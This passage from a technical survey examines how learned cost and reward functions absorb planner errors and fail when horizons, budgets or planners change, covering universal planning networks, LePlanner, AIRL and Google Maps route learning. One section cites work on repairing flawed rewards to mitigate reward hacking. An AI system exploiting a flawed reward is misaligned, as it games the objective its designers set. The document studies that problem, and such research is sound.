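A steady push away from the target therefore makes the demonstrator look less keen to reach it. This is absorbed error, because the true $\theta$ no longer fits the recorded trajectory best. Disturbances that average to zero and don't depend on the state do less harm as the amount of data grows.

Simulations of a cart-pole, a quadrotor, a robot arm and a rocket support this explanation. Closed-loop training recovered the true parameters almost exactly. The researchers then changed the horizon to 20 steps, picked new starting states and added random disturbances. On average, controllers with the closed-loop parameters had about the same true cost as those with the true parameters, while controllers with the open-loop parameters did significantly worse. But training also fitted the robots' dynamics, and open-loop training got some of those wrong, so errors in the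 learned cost function don't explain all of the difference.

### More gradient steps in universal planning networks

In *Universal Planning Networks*, Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues (2018) learned a cost together with a latent world model like the one in Singh's experiments. The cost of a plan is the distance between its predicted final state and a goal image, measured in the model's encoding. The planner starts from random actions and improves them with a fixed number of gradient steps. Training compares the resulting actions with an expert's and passes the error back through every planning step, so both the cost and the model can adapt to the number of steps.

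The test used a simulated three-jointed arm that had to reach goals among obstacles. After training on 20,000 demonstrations, the arm succeeded in 38.1% of attempts with 40 planning steps and 64.4% with 160. Training on 40,000 demonstrations instead gave 64.8% with 40 steps, so in this case quadrupling the planning steps raised the success rate about as much as doubling the data. The expert itself succeeded in 73.1% of attempts. Using 160 steps did better than using 40 for every number of demonstrations tested, though the advantage shrank as the number of demonstrations increased.

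The random starting plans may explain why the extra steps helped, because varied starts favour a steeper bowl over one with a shifted minimum. For a bowl-shaped cost, let $r$ be the fraction of the initial distance to the minimum that remains after the training number of steps. In Srinivas and colleagues' system, each action starts at a random value between −1 and 1. To match an expert action $d$ on average, the minimum has to be at $d/(1-r)$, and the average squared error is then

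$$\frac{r^2}{3}.$$

Training can reduce this error only by making $r$ smaller. As $r$ shrinks, the minimum moves to $d$, and further steps do no harm.

The same calculation shows that the planner can improve with more steps even if the cost has absorbed its error. Suppose something keeps $r$ at 0.3 and the expert's action is 0.5, which puts the cost's minimum at 0.71. The root-mean-square error is 0.17 at the training number of steps, 0.16 at twice that number and 0.21 at convergence. The extra steps first lower the error by reducing the scatter left by the random starts, then raise it by bringing every run closer to the wrong minimum. We therefore cannot infer from an improvement at 160 steps what would happen at 1,000.

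Srinivas and colleagues also tested the learned distance without the learned model. They defined a reward that rises as the learned distance between the current image and the goal image falls, and trained new policies on it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On one arrangement of obstacles, these policies reached fixed goals in 69.8% of attempts and varying goals in 71.1%. Neither the expert nor the original network planning with 160 steps exceeded 52%. The learned distance reflected something about the obstacles, since it was larger for some positions near the goal than for others further away in space.

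A distance learned from arms with three and four joints also worked as a reward for an arm with five. A distance learned from a simple point robot guided a four-legged robot around obstacles, in one task over 8,000 time steps. A humanoid needed an extra reward for staying on its feet, because a point robot cannot fall over and its demonstrations contained nothing about balance. When the researchers ended the episode after a fall but gave no extra reward, the humanoid kept close to the side walls for balance and neglected the route to the goal.

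In this experiment, the distance changed from a terminal cost to a reward given at every step. Such a change can count future rewards many times, as the three-step example showed for a reward shaped like a value function. Here it did little visible harm, probably because the reward is highest at the goal. Summing it over many steps still favours arriving early and staying there, although it may change which route is best.

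### Training for longer on a repaired reward

In reinforcement learning, the budget is the number of training steps a policy gets. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) started from hand-written rewards with known flaws and learned a correction to each. In every round they trained a policy on the current reward, compared its behaviour with a reference policy's, and adjusted the correction to fit preferences between the two. They simulated the preferences from a known true reward.

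Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then froze the repaired rewards and trained new policies from scratch, for longer than the policies used in the repair. In traffic control and pandemic planning, performance under the true reward held steady or improved. In a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes, the new policies were near-optimal after the original number of training steps but got worse with substantially more. Each result is an average over three runs. They recommend training new policies for about as long as those used in the repair.

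The diabetes result looks like absorbed error but probably has another cause. The probability that a simulated judge prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2))}},$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of a trajectory. The policy decides which trajectories the judge compares, but it does not enter the formula. The true reward therefore predicts the preferences correctly however badly the policy was trained. (The method also includes penalties that keep the correction small, which could distort it, but they fade over the rounds.) A likelier explanation is poor coverage: longer training led the policy to behaviour that no comparison had tested. New comparisons using the longer-trained policies could fix that.

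### Learned planners with a fixed cost

*LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) shows how extra computation can fail when the cost was never trained. The researchers froze a world model and its cost, the distance to the goal image, and trained a network to improve plans. The network reads a plan, its predicted outcome and the remaining distance, then outputs a correction. During training it corrected each plan three times, and the predicted distance at the end of the plan fell from 0.058 to 0.026, 0.017 and then 0.015. When the researchers let the trained network make more corrections, the predicted cost fell through the fifth correction and rose from the sixth.

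The cause is the update rule. Gradient descent stops changing a plan when the slope reaches zero, but a learned correction need not be zero at a good plan. Each further refinement changed LePlanner's plans by about the same amount. Bansal and colleagues measured only the predicted cost in this test, so the effect on task success is unknown. Still, the result means that a learned planner can depend on the amount of planning used in training even when its cost function does not.

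*When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models* describes a different kind of failure, in which the predicted cost fell but the task failed. Chen (2026) trained a much smaller network to imitate an optimiser's improvements to plans, again with the model and the distance frozen. The task was PushT, in which a simulated pusher has to move a T-shaped block into a target pose. Chen replayed the first ten commands of an episode, so that every run was identical up to that point, then gave the next planning decision 4, 8 or 12 updates and every later decision 8. Across 16 cases (eight scenes with two related world models each), the planner succeeded 9 times with 4 updates, 8 times with 8 and 7 times with 12.

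Both lost successes came from one scene. In the other seven, the number of updates did not change whether the planner succeeded. With one world model, the plan after 4 updates had a cost of 19.7 and the episode succeeded, while 8 or 12 updates lowered the cost to 10.3 and the episode failed. With the other model, 4 or 8 updates gave a cost of 21.7 and success, and 12 gave 7.5 and failure. The planner returned the lowest-cost plan it had evaluated, so the extra updates could not have raised the cost. The cost may have been misleading, because the model predicted badly or because the distance to the goal image was a poor guide to success. Later decisions in the episode may also have caused the failures. Chen leaves the cause open, and one scene out of eight is too little to show how often extra planning hurts.

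Episodic planning networks, an earlier system, learn the whole planning computation and have no separate cost function. In *Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments*, Ritter, Faulkner and colleagues (2020) trained agents to navigate unfamiliar neighbourhoods using street photographs. Before each move, the network passes its memories of the neighbourhood through the same layer several times. Agents trained with more passes performed better. The advantage of four passes over two was larger on maps with seven and nine intersections than on maps with five, the size used in training.

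Ritter and colleagues then froze a trained network and tested how well a small decoder could read the distance to the goal from the network's output after one to six passes. Accuracy rose steadily with more passes, mostly for places far from the goal. This resembles value iteration, a standard planning algorithm in which each pass carries information about the goal one step further out. Because they trained a new decoder for each number of passes, the result shows that further passes add useful information, but not that the original agent could use it without retraining.

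### Replanning more often

A planner also uses more computation if it replans more often. Bansal and colleagues found that this made an early version of LePlanner perform worse, although it should normally help because each new plan starts from an up-to-date view of the world. This version's plans consisted of five blocks of actions, and training rewarded it mainly for being at the goal at the end of the fifth. The table gives success rates on 50 PushT episodes. The cross-entropy method (CEM) is a search that samples many plans, keeps the best and samples new ones near them.

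| Planner | Replans after every block | Carries out all five blocks |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 34% | 90% |
| LePlanner, trained to be at the goal after five blocks | 52% | 88% |
| LePlanner, trained to arrive as soon as the goal is due and stay | 94% | 88% |

Each replan moves the deadline five blocks into the future. A planner that only has to be at the goal by then can keep approaching without ever arriving. Bansal and colleagues fitted the remaining distance after each replan with the formula

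$$D_{n+1}=cD_n+b,$$

which settles at $b/(1-c)$. The early version had $c=0.579$ and $b=0.041$, so it settled at a distance of about 0.097, apparently too far away to count as success. This is why more time did not help: the success rate was 50% with 50 actions, 48% with 100 and 50% with 200.

The final version measures the distance at whichever of the five blocks the recorded data reached the goal in, and then penalises moving away. This lowered the resting distance to about 0.039. In separate tests, changing the arrival time was enough to restore the success rate, and the penalty for moving away had no measurable effect on it.

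The same problem could affect a terminal cost learned from demonstrations. If training compares complete plans with complete demonstrations, a cost that requires arrival only at the last step can fit the demonstrations perfectly. Under MPC, which replans at each step, the planner can then postpone arrival indefinitely.

### Training conditions that go with improvement

Extra computation helped the quadrotor when training had found good weights at a horizon long enough for the whole task. The simulations help explain why, because training recovered nearly the true parameters there and left no correction for the planner's errors that could fail at a new horizon. The closed-loop loss mattered as much as the horizon, because the open-loop loss, with the same planner and demonstration, put the effect of the disturbances into the cost.

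Varied starting points probably helped universal planning networks in a similar way, by favouring costs on which the planner converges. Supervising several budgets at once helps less. LePlanner's training scored the plan before the first of three refinements and after each one. When refinement continued past the third, the predicted cost fell for two more refinements and then rose. For rewards learned from preferences, the comparisons need to include behaviour from policies trained for as long as the final one.

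An engineer can learn more by testing several budgets than by making a single comparison, especially if they record the predicted cost and the real outcome separately. If the predicted cost rises with more computation, as it did for LePlanner, the update rule is at fault. If the predicted cost falls while the outcome gets worse, the cost or the model is probably at fault, and rerunning the test with a more accurate model can help show which. None of the experiments above trained a cost through a planner whose horizon was clearly too short for the task and then lengthened that horizon. The double-counting example predicts the most harm in that case.

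## Using the learned cost with a different planner or learning algorithm

Replacing the planner is a bigger change than giving it more time. An engineer might learn a cost using a gradient descent planner and later use it with a sampling search, or learn a reward with one reinforcement learning algorithm and train the next robot on it with another. The reinforcement learning algorithm serves as the planner here, since it takes a reward and returns behaviour. Any correction for the old planner's errors stays in the cost, but the new planner makes different errors.

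Most of the evidence comes from retraining tests, in which researchers freeze a learned reward, train a new policy on it from scratch and check whether the intended behaviour returns. They usually keep the same algorithm, so the test changes the policy's starting point but not the planner. A learned reward should pass this test more easily than one that changes the planner, yet some fail.

### Retraining a policy on a frozen reward

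In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards from preferences instead of demonstrations. They trained a reward network alongside a first policy, which learned from the network's current reward. A simulated judge used the true reward to compare pairs of short clips of the policy's behaviour, and the network learned to predict the judge's choices. They then froze the network and trained new policies on its reward.

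One test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The researchers trained both the first policy and the new ones with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using the same settings. They kept the number of comparisons at 2,000 and varied the first policy's total training up to 8 million steps. For each amount, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward. First policies that trained longer performed better, but the new policies trained on the resulting rewards performed worse.

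Absorbed error is an unlikely cause. A longer-trained policy makes fewer errors for the reward to correct, so if absorbed error were the problem, retraining should have gone better after longer training. The true reward also predicts the judge's choices best no matter how poor the first policy is, as it did in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the clips covered too little of the range from bad to good running. Most clips from one 8-million-step run showed good running, while those from a 1-million-step run were spread more evenly. A new policy starts out running badly, and the 8-million-step clips included few examples of the stages between running badly and running well.

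Another test did change the planner. In a 20×20 grid with two rooms joined by a narrow gap, the true reward favoured staying in the inner room. The first policy was learned by trial and error, but for retraining the researchers computed the best policy for the frozen reward exactly (with a little randomness in its choices). Over 20 runs, some of the new policies did much better than the first ones, and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The first policies had mostly stayed in the inner room, so the clips contained little about the outer one. The network therefore gave some outer cells high rewards by accident, and an exact solver finds them because it evaluates every cell.

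Averaging five reward networks removed the failures, because the networks rarely make the same accidental error in the same cell. Every new policy then did at least as well as the corresponding first policy. The averaging hardly affected the first policies, whose performance had not revealed the problem.

### Rewards that only guide the current policy

Rewards learned from demonstrations can also fail the retraining test, and here the training algorithm's limits contribute more clearly to the failure. Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) studied adversarial imitation in *EvIL*. A network called a discriminator learns to tell the expert's states from the learner's, and its output serves as the reward. The learner improves its policy only slightly before the discriminator changes again, whereas the original form of maximum-entropy IRL solves the whole planning problem after each change to the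 reward.

Sapora and colleagues learned a reward from 100 expert trajectories, then trained new policies on the final reward in the same environment, using PPO for both stages. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, ended with a negative true return, and three other robots (Hopper, Walker and Humanoid) stopped improving well short of the expert.

A reward that changes along with the policy only has to improve the current policy. Suppose the policy often falls over at first, so the discriminator learns to penalise falls. Once the policy stays upright, the discriminator no longer trains on new falls, and the penalty can fade. If it does, training ends with a good policy but a reward that would not teach a new policy to stay upright.

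Sapora and colleagues made three main changes. They kept the trajectories of all past policies, so the discriminator continued to train on early mistakes. They averaged five discriminators, each trained against its own policy. They also restarted policies at random during training, often at first and less often later, so the reward repeatedly had to guide an untrained policy. With these and some smaller changes, new policies came significantly closer to the expert, given enough training.

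Retraining was still slow for Walker and Ant. To speed it up, the researchers added a shaping term and tuned it with an evolutionary search over 300 generations, scoring each of 64 candidates by how quickly a new policy learned. The term suits one learning algorithm, but shaping doesn't change which policy is best. In theory, the optimal policy's value function is an ideal potential for shaping. Using an estimate of the expert's value function helped Ant but slowed learning for the other three robots, perhaps because the estimate was accurate only in states that experts visit.

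In an earlier study, new policies trained well on learned rewards. In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) used one expert trajectory to learn a single fixed reward function by matching the states the policy visits to the expert's. They then trained a new SAC policy on the frozen reward until the policy stopped improving. The table gives true returns as a fraction of the expert's, with f-IRL averaged over its three variants.

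| Method and policy | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL, first policy | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| f-IRL, new policy | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, first policy | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, new policy | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

The new policies did about as well as the first ones, and better on Ant. A shortage of demonstrations therefore cannot explain the failures in *EvIL*, which had a hundred times as many trajectories. The two studies also differ in their learning algorithms, simulators and methods of learning the reward, so the comparison doesn't prove that partial policy training caused the failures. Ni and colleagues also tested adversarial IRL (AIRL), which was designed to recover reusable rewards. A new policy trained on its reward got a return of −0.03 on HalfCheetah, but the first policy had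 reached only 0.19, so there was little good behaviour to recover. The expert, the first policy and the new policy all used SAC, so none of these figures measures the effect of changing the algorithm.

Some later rewards have also passed the retraining test. *IR$^3$* (2026) inferred a reward from the outputs of a trained language model. A new model trained on that reward scored 4.41 on the true reward, against 4.55 for the original model and 2.15 for the starting model. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, learned a cost from judgements of whether stretches of behaviour were safe, then used it to train a robot with a different body from scratch, without new feedback. Learning from these judgements, like learning from preferences, does not train the cost to correct the first policy's errors. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via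 Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) learns its reward from recorded data without alternating between reward and policy updates. It evaluates that reward on two of its tasks by retraining with SAC.

### Hand-written rewards and the algorithms used to tune them

People can fit a reward to a learning algorithm by hand. They try a reward, see how the agent behaves and adjust it, much as the training loop does. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how such rewards work with a different algorithm.

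Their agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Each episode lasted 200 steps, and the agent's score was the number of steps it spent not hungry. A reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. After removing obviously wrong combinations, the researchers tested 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning under different settings. They also tested 107 human-written reward functions with Q-learning and three neural-network methods, PPO, A2C and DDQN. They ranked the reward functions by the agent's total score during training, then measured the correlation between rankings, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship.

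| Change | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO to Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| Four other pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

Knowing which rewards work best with one algorithm helps little in choosing a reward for another. For example, one reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 runs, its average score was about 94,000 with a discount factor of 0.8 but only about 13,000 with 0.99.

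The correlations probably overstate the risk to the final behaviour. Each score is a total over all of training, so a reward that leads to the right behaviour slowly ranks below one that leads to it quickly. All 107 hand-written rewards had the correct optimal policy in the easier layouts, which suggests that many of the differences between algorithms came from learning speed. Averages over ten runs are also noisy. One reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, but in 30 further runs the gap shrank to about 124,000, as one would expect if the researchers had picked this reward for its large gap.

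Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. They counted a person's final reward as overfitted if an earlier reward by the same person scored at least 20,000 higher with at least one of PPO, A2C and DDQN. Of the 22 people who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. This criterion is easy to meet, because 20,000 is only 2% of the highest possible score and a gap with one algorithm was enough. But some gaps were far larger. One person tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN, then chose one that scored 1,031.

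A more basic error was also common, with 53% of the participants choosing a final reward whose optimal policy was wrong in at least one layout. Most participants set the rewards according to how good they thought it was to be in each state. One person gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, which made it optimal to stay at the water and drink forever. Such judgements resemble a value function, which already includes future rewards, so adding them up over many steps counts the same rewards repeatedly.

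### Learning with one route planner and serving with another

Google Maps uses a much larger set of learned rewards, and its engineers change the planner deliberately. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) describes rewards learned from 110 million recorded trips for a road network of 200 million states. The method, receding-horizon inverse planning (RHIP), uses a random policy that favours actions leading to higher reward for the first $H$ steps away from the demonstrated route. It then follows the highest-reward path to the destination. RHIP becomes maximum-margin planning when $H=0$ and maximum-entropy IRL when $H$ is unlimited.

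The random policy is too slow for live requests because the system would have to evaluate it for each request and each step. The engineers therefore compute the reward of every road segment in advance, and a fast graph search finds the highest-reward path when someone asks for a route.

For maximum-entropy IRL, this change of planner is mild. A route $\tau$ with a higher total reward $r(\tau)$ always has a higher probability under the training model, so

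$$\arg\max_\tau \frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{Z}=\arg\max_\tau r(\tau).$$

The search returns the route that the training model makes most likely. Both planners use the same map and plan all the way to the destination, so switching between them introduces no new horizon or model error. For RHIP with a limited $H$, the route the search returns need not be exactly the most likely one.

The choice of training planner can still affect the learned costs. Suppose a left turn leads to one route that costs 10, and a right turn leads to five routes that cost 11 each. Maximum-entropy IRL adds up the probabilities of the five routes and predicts that drivers turn right 65% of the time. If drivers really compare only the best route on each side, and so turn left 73% of the time, training has to make the left-hand route about 2.6 cheaper than each of the others, instead of 1, to match them. A shortest-path search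 chooses left with either difference. But if roadworks add 2 to the cost of the left-hand route, turning right becomes better by 1 under the true costs, while turning left is still better by 0.6 under the learned costs.

Barnes and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why a horizon of 10 gave the most accurate routes. People may weigh many alternatives nearby and use a rougher estimate further away. If so, a model that does only one of these would not describe them correctly.

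Barnes and colleagues measured every method's accuracy with the serving planner. They took the highest-reward path and counted it as correct only if it matched the recorded trip exactly. The table gives results for nine test cities, using the most flexible reward, which is a neural network plus a separate number for each road segment.

| Planner used in learning | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
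| Highest-reward path only (maximum-margin planning) | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| One random step, then the highest-reward path | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| RHIP, with $H$ chosen by tuning | 50.3% | 55.6% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 50.1% | 54.9% |

Learning through a planner close to the one used for serving gave the worst results. The methods also use different losses, so this doesn't show that matching the planners is harmful. Maximum-margin planning handles inconsistent drivers poorly, whereas a stochastic policy allows for some inconsistency. The differences among the other three methods are small. In the worldwide driving test, RHIP's accuracy was 49.6%, compared with 42.8% for travel times with hand-tuned penalties.

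A reward's fit under the training planner poorly predicted its accuracy under the serving planner. With maximum-entropy IRL, the neural network alone had an average negative log-likelihood of 3.7 on driving routes (lower is better), compared with 26.7 for the reward that had only a separate number for each segment. Under the serving planner, however, the per-segment reward matched 49.2% of routes and the network 45.4%. A few trips with extremely low probability can greatly raise the average negative log-likelihood, but each counts as one miss in the accuracy.

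The separate numbers also compensated for errors in the map. On one road in Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a gated segment as private, although the gate never closes. The original reward sent drivers on a long detour, and learning added a large bonus to the segment that cancelled the penalty. Because the two planners use the same map, the bonus still offsets the error after a switch from one to the other. If someone later corrected the map but kept the bonus, the planner could send drivers through the segment even when they had better routes.

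### Poor coverage, hard tasks and planner errors

A learned reward can fail when a new algorithm visits states that training didn't cover. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) learned costs for robot tasks by sampling behaviour near the demonstrations. The cost for placing a dish in a rack also worked for new rack positions, but the cost for pouring worked less often at new positions. When they continued learning the cost at the new position, the policy succeeded. They attribute the weaker pouring results to the cost being accurate only near the states they had sampled. Singh's cost for latent world models also got worse on unfamiliar states, although it was fitted without a planner.

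The new algorithm may also do poorly because the task itself is hard for it, which a control run with the true reward can rule out. Ni and colleagues ran this control when they used rewards learned on the four-legged Ant to train a version with two shrunken, disabled legs. The f-IRL reward gave a return of 141.1 and the maximum-entropy reward 145.5, but the true reward gave 315.5. The algorithm could therefore learn the task, and most of the shortfall came from the learned rewards. The first stage also used SAC, but on a different body, so the shortfall may come from states that the healthy Ant never visited or from a reward that partly described its gait.

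*Does Latent Context Help?* (2026), a study of Arctic shipping, comes closest to separating the effects of the planner. Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues learned rewards from 3,186 voyages. They learned a linear reward through soft value iteration, the planning method behind maximum-entropy IRL, and trained a neural-network reward adversarially alongside a PPO policy.

The linear reward did best at planning complete routes, which differed from the real ones by 45.6 km on a measure of the largest gap between two routes. The network's routes were at least 12 times too long, and using soft value iteration with the network's reward still left a gap of 947 km. But the order reversed when new PPO agents were trained on the frozen rewards. Agents trained on the network's reward reached the goal in 59.1% of test episodes, while those trained on the linear reward did worst.

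Each reward did better with the planner it came from, as we would expect if it had absorbed that planner's errors. But the two rewards also differ in form, so the network may just be easier for PPO to learn from. The planners also treat time differently. Soft value iteration added up rewards without discounting over as many as 512 steps, while PPO presumably used a discount factor of 0.99. If the network's reward is positive on most steps, planning without a discount could favour long detours. Nobody knows the ships' true objective, so Vaidheeswaran and colleagues could not check either reward against it.

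### A crossed experiment with two planners

A cleaner experiment would use a simulation with a known true objective and two planners, A and B. Researchers would learn one cost through each planner from the same demonstrations, using the same form of cost and the same loss. They would then run both costs with both planners, and score every result by the true objective. Let $J_{XY}$ be the true cost when planner $Y$ uses the cost learned through planner $X$. The penalty for mixing them is

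$$(J_{AB}-J_{BB})+(J_{BA}-J_{AA}).$$

If one planner or one cost is better overall, that difference cancels in the sum. The sum is positive only if, on average, the costs work better with the planners they were trained through.

In the left-turn example, planner A omits the 20-second wait at left turns and planner B includes it. Learning through A adds a 20-second penalty, while learning through B needs no penalty and can keep the true objective. The table gives the true total time of the two trips, in seconds.

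| Cost | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Learned through A | 630 | 640 |
| Learned through B | 640 | 630 |
| True objective | 640 | 630 |

Using a learned cost with a different planner adds 20 seconds. The last row separates a planner's own losses from those due to the learned cost. Planner A takes 640 seconds with the true objective, so its learned cost saves 10 seconds with planner A and adds 10 with planner B.

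Poor coverage could also produce a positive sum, because each planner visits different states during training. To separate the two causes, researchers could repeat the experiment with demonstrations that planner A itself produces from the true objective. The true objective then fits the demonstrations perfectly when learning through A, so the cost has no planner errors to absorb. If the cost learned from these demonstrations also fails with B, the cause is ambiguity or poor coverage. If only the cost learned from a better demonstrator fails, absorbed error is the more likely cause. The two sets of demonstrations may cover different states, so researchers should also check whether B's bad plans pass through states that training visited. In the left-turn example they do, because both routes were available on both trips during training.

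A simpler check needs only one planner. Researchers can start training with the cost set to the true objective. If the cost then moves away from that objective while the loss falls on both the training demonstrations and held-out ones, the cost is compensating for a difference between the planner and the demonstrator.

Existing studies cover parts of this design. McKinney and colleagues' grid had a known objective and two ways of finding a policy, but they learned the rewards from preferences using only one of the two. The Google Maps comparison used several planners for training but only one for serving. Cao, Xu and colleagues tested their quadrotor cost with new starting points, goals, gate positions and a longer horizon, but always with the same planner. They concluded that the cost works only in situations close to those in training. The distance learned in universal planning networks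 was transferred from gradient-based planning to PPO, but only in that direction.

A brief literature search found no study of all four combinations for costs learned through MPC or trajectory optimisation. Jain and colleagues' driving scenarios would suit such a study, because the true cost is known and the planner's horizon and number of starting plans are easy to change.

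## Ways to keep planner errors out of the learned cost

In the left-turn example, training could change only the cost, so the cost absorbed the correction for the missing 20-second wait. Engineers can avoid this by letting training also change a component they discard before reusing the cost, such as a value function. They can also make the training planner more like the demonstrator, which leaves less to correct, or train under conditions so varied that no single correction fits them all.

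### Splitting the reward from a shaping term

A shaping term can make up for a short horizon, so it helps to learn that term separately from the reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built this split into adversarial IRL (AIRL). Their discriminator estimates the probability that a step from state $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ came from the expert as

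$$D=\frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi(a|s)},\qquad f=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s),$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's current policy. The policy trains on all of $f$, but only the reward $g$ goes on to new tasks. The potential $h$ stays behind.

Training settles when the policy matches the expert's policy $\pi_E$ and the discriminator can only guess. Setting $D$ to one half gives $f=\log\pi_E(a|s)$. For an expert who chooses somewhat at random, favouring better actions, this logarithm is the action's long-run value minus the value of the state. If actions have certain outcomes and the true reward $r$ depends only on the state, then

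$$g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)=r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s).$$

One solution is $g=r$ and $h=V$. Fu and colleagues proved that it is the only one, apart from added constants, if the states are sufficiently connected.

Fu and colleagues' formulas suggest that the split can remove horizon errors, although their paper does not analyse short horizons. A one-step planner that picks actions with probability proportional to $e^f$ reproduces the expert exactly. Planning further ahead does not change its choices, because every state has the value $\log\sum_a e^{f(s,a)}=\log 1=0$. The true reward can therefore serve as $g$ for any training horizon, and a planner with an unlimited horizon can use $g$ alone without counting the future twice. A short-horizon planner still needs $h$ as a terminal value, added once at its last planned state.

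The connection condition rules out some simple environments, such as a chessboard on which a robot has to move to a neighbouring square at every step. Adding $c$ to both $g$ and $h$ on the white squares, and subtracting $\gamma c$ from $g$ on the black ones, leaves $f$ unchanged for every move. If the robot later gains the ability to stay still, this altered reward may make it wait on a white square for no reason. Demonstrations from a robot that could already stay still would rule out this alteration.

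Fu and colleagues tested the split on random problems with 16 states and four actions. The state-only reward matched the true one, and a policy optimised for it after the dynamics changed was optimal. When $g$ could also depend on actions, it learned the expert's action preferences for the old dynamics, and the new policy did little better than acting at random. They also transferred a reward from the healthy Ant to the one with two disabled legs, as Ni and colleagues later did. The state-only reward led to a return of 130.3, less than half the return from the true reward, while most of the alternatives led to negative returns. This test changed the robot's body but kept the same learning algorithm, so it does not show whether the reward would transfer to a different planner.

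A drawback of the split is that a state-only reward cannot penalize harsh braking or wasted energy. In imitation on HalfCheetah without transfer, the state-only reward gave a return of 892, compared with 1,840 for a reward that could depend on actions. The losses on three other robots were smaller. The potential also doesn't help with errors that aren't shaping terms. For example, a left-turn penalty changes the ranking of two routes with the same start and end, which no potential can do.

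### A separate critic for each planning depth

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* keeps the value beyond the horizon out of the reward by removing the potential, which would act as a terminal value for every planning depth. The method, called SC-AIRL, trains a policy for each depth under one shared reward. Each policy has its own critic, a network that estimates the reward still to come.

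During training, the discriminator compares a person's actions with an equal mixture of these policies. The researchers then freeze the reward and policies and fit a router, a small network that weights the depths according to the situation. They learned a separate reward for each of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway. The table gives the share of actions predicted correctly in episodes held back from training.

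| Method | Crossing a road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One depth with its own critic | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Several depths, same weights throughout an episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| SC-AIRL | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Copying actions without learning a reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |

These accuracies measure how well a method imitates behavior, not whether it recovers the true reward. Copying actions directly did best, but that doesn't mean it recovered anyone's preferences. The researchers do not treat their reward as the true one or transfer it to other dynamics.

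For the same person, the rewards learned by SC-AIRL and standard AIRL had an average correlation of about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 in the overtaking task. Repeated runs of the same method correlated only slightly more, at 0.80 to 0.85 for crossing and 0.83 to 0.88 for overtaking. Changing the planner therefore had little effect on the learned reward, and most of the gain in accuracy probably came from the policies and the router.

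The crossing reward also seems to contain little stored planning. The researchers sorted situations into ten types by position on the road and closeness of the cars. The reward favoured stepping forward over waiting in all ten, although people waited more often than they stepped forward in six, and the SC-AIRL policy did so in four. The policy's waiting therefore came from looking ahead. But the researchers also gave the policies the task's own rewards for finishing and penalties for collisions, which may have made waiting worthwhile. Without them, the learned reward might have had to penalise stepping forward.

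Depth makes a difference only because the critics have errors. If they were exact, each would supply the reward beyond its policy's horizon. The shared reward can still learn the critics' errors. Training took 4.0 to 4.4 times as much processor time per round as standard AIRL.

### Inferring the demonstrator's planner

A perfect training planner distorts the learned cost when the demonstrator plans badly, just as a weak planner does when the demonstrator plans well. In both cases, training adjusts the cost to account for the difference in planning. If training also infers how the demonstrator plans, an engineer can keep the learned cost and use it with a better planner.

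A reward and a planning limit are hard to separate because different combinations of the two can produce the same valuations. Suppose one person values a reward that arrives in one step at 2, and another values it at 3.6. The reward could be 4, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, or 8, with factors of 0.25 and 0.45. The second person is more patient in both cases. But if the reward is moved to two steps away and the alternative is 2 immediately, the second person should wait in the first case, where the delayed reward is worth $0.9^2\times4=3.24$, and take the 2 in the second case, where it is worth $0.45^2\times8=1.62$. Observing choices at both delays would distinguish the cases, because the reward's value at two steps divided by its value at one step is the discount factor.

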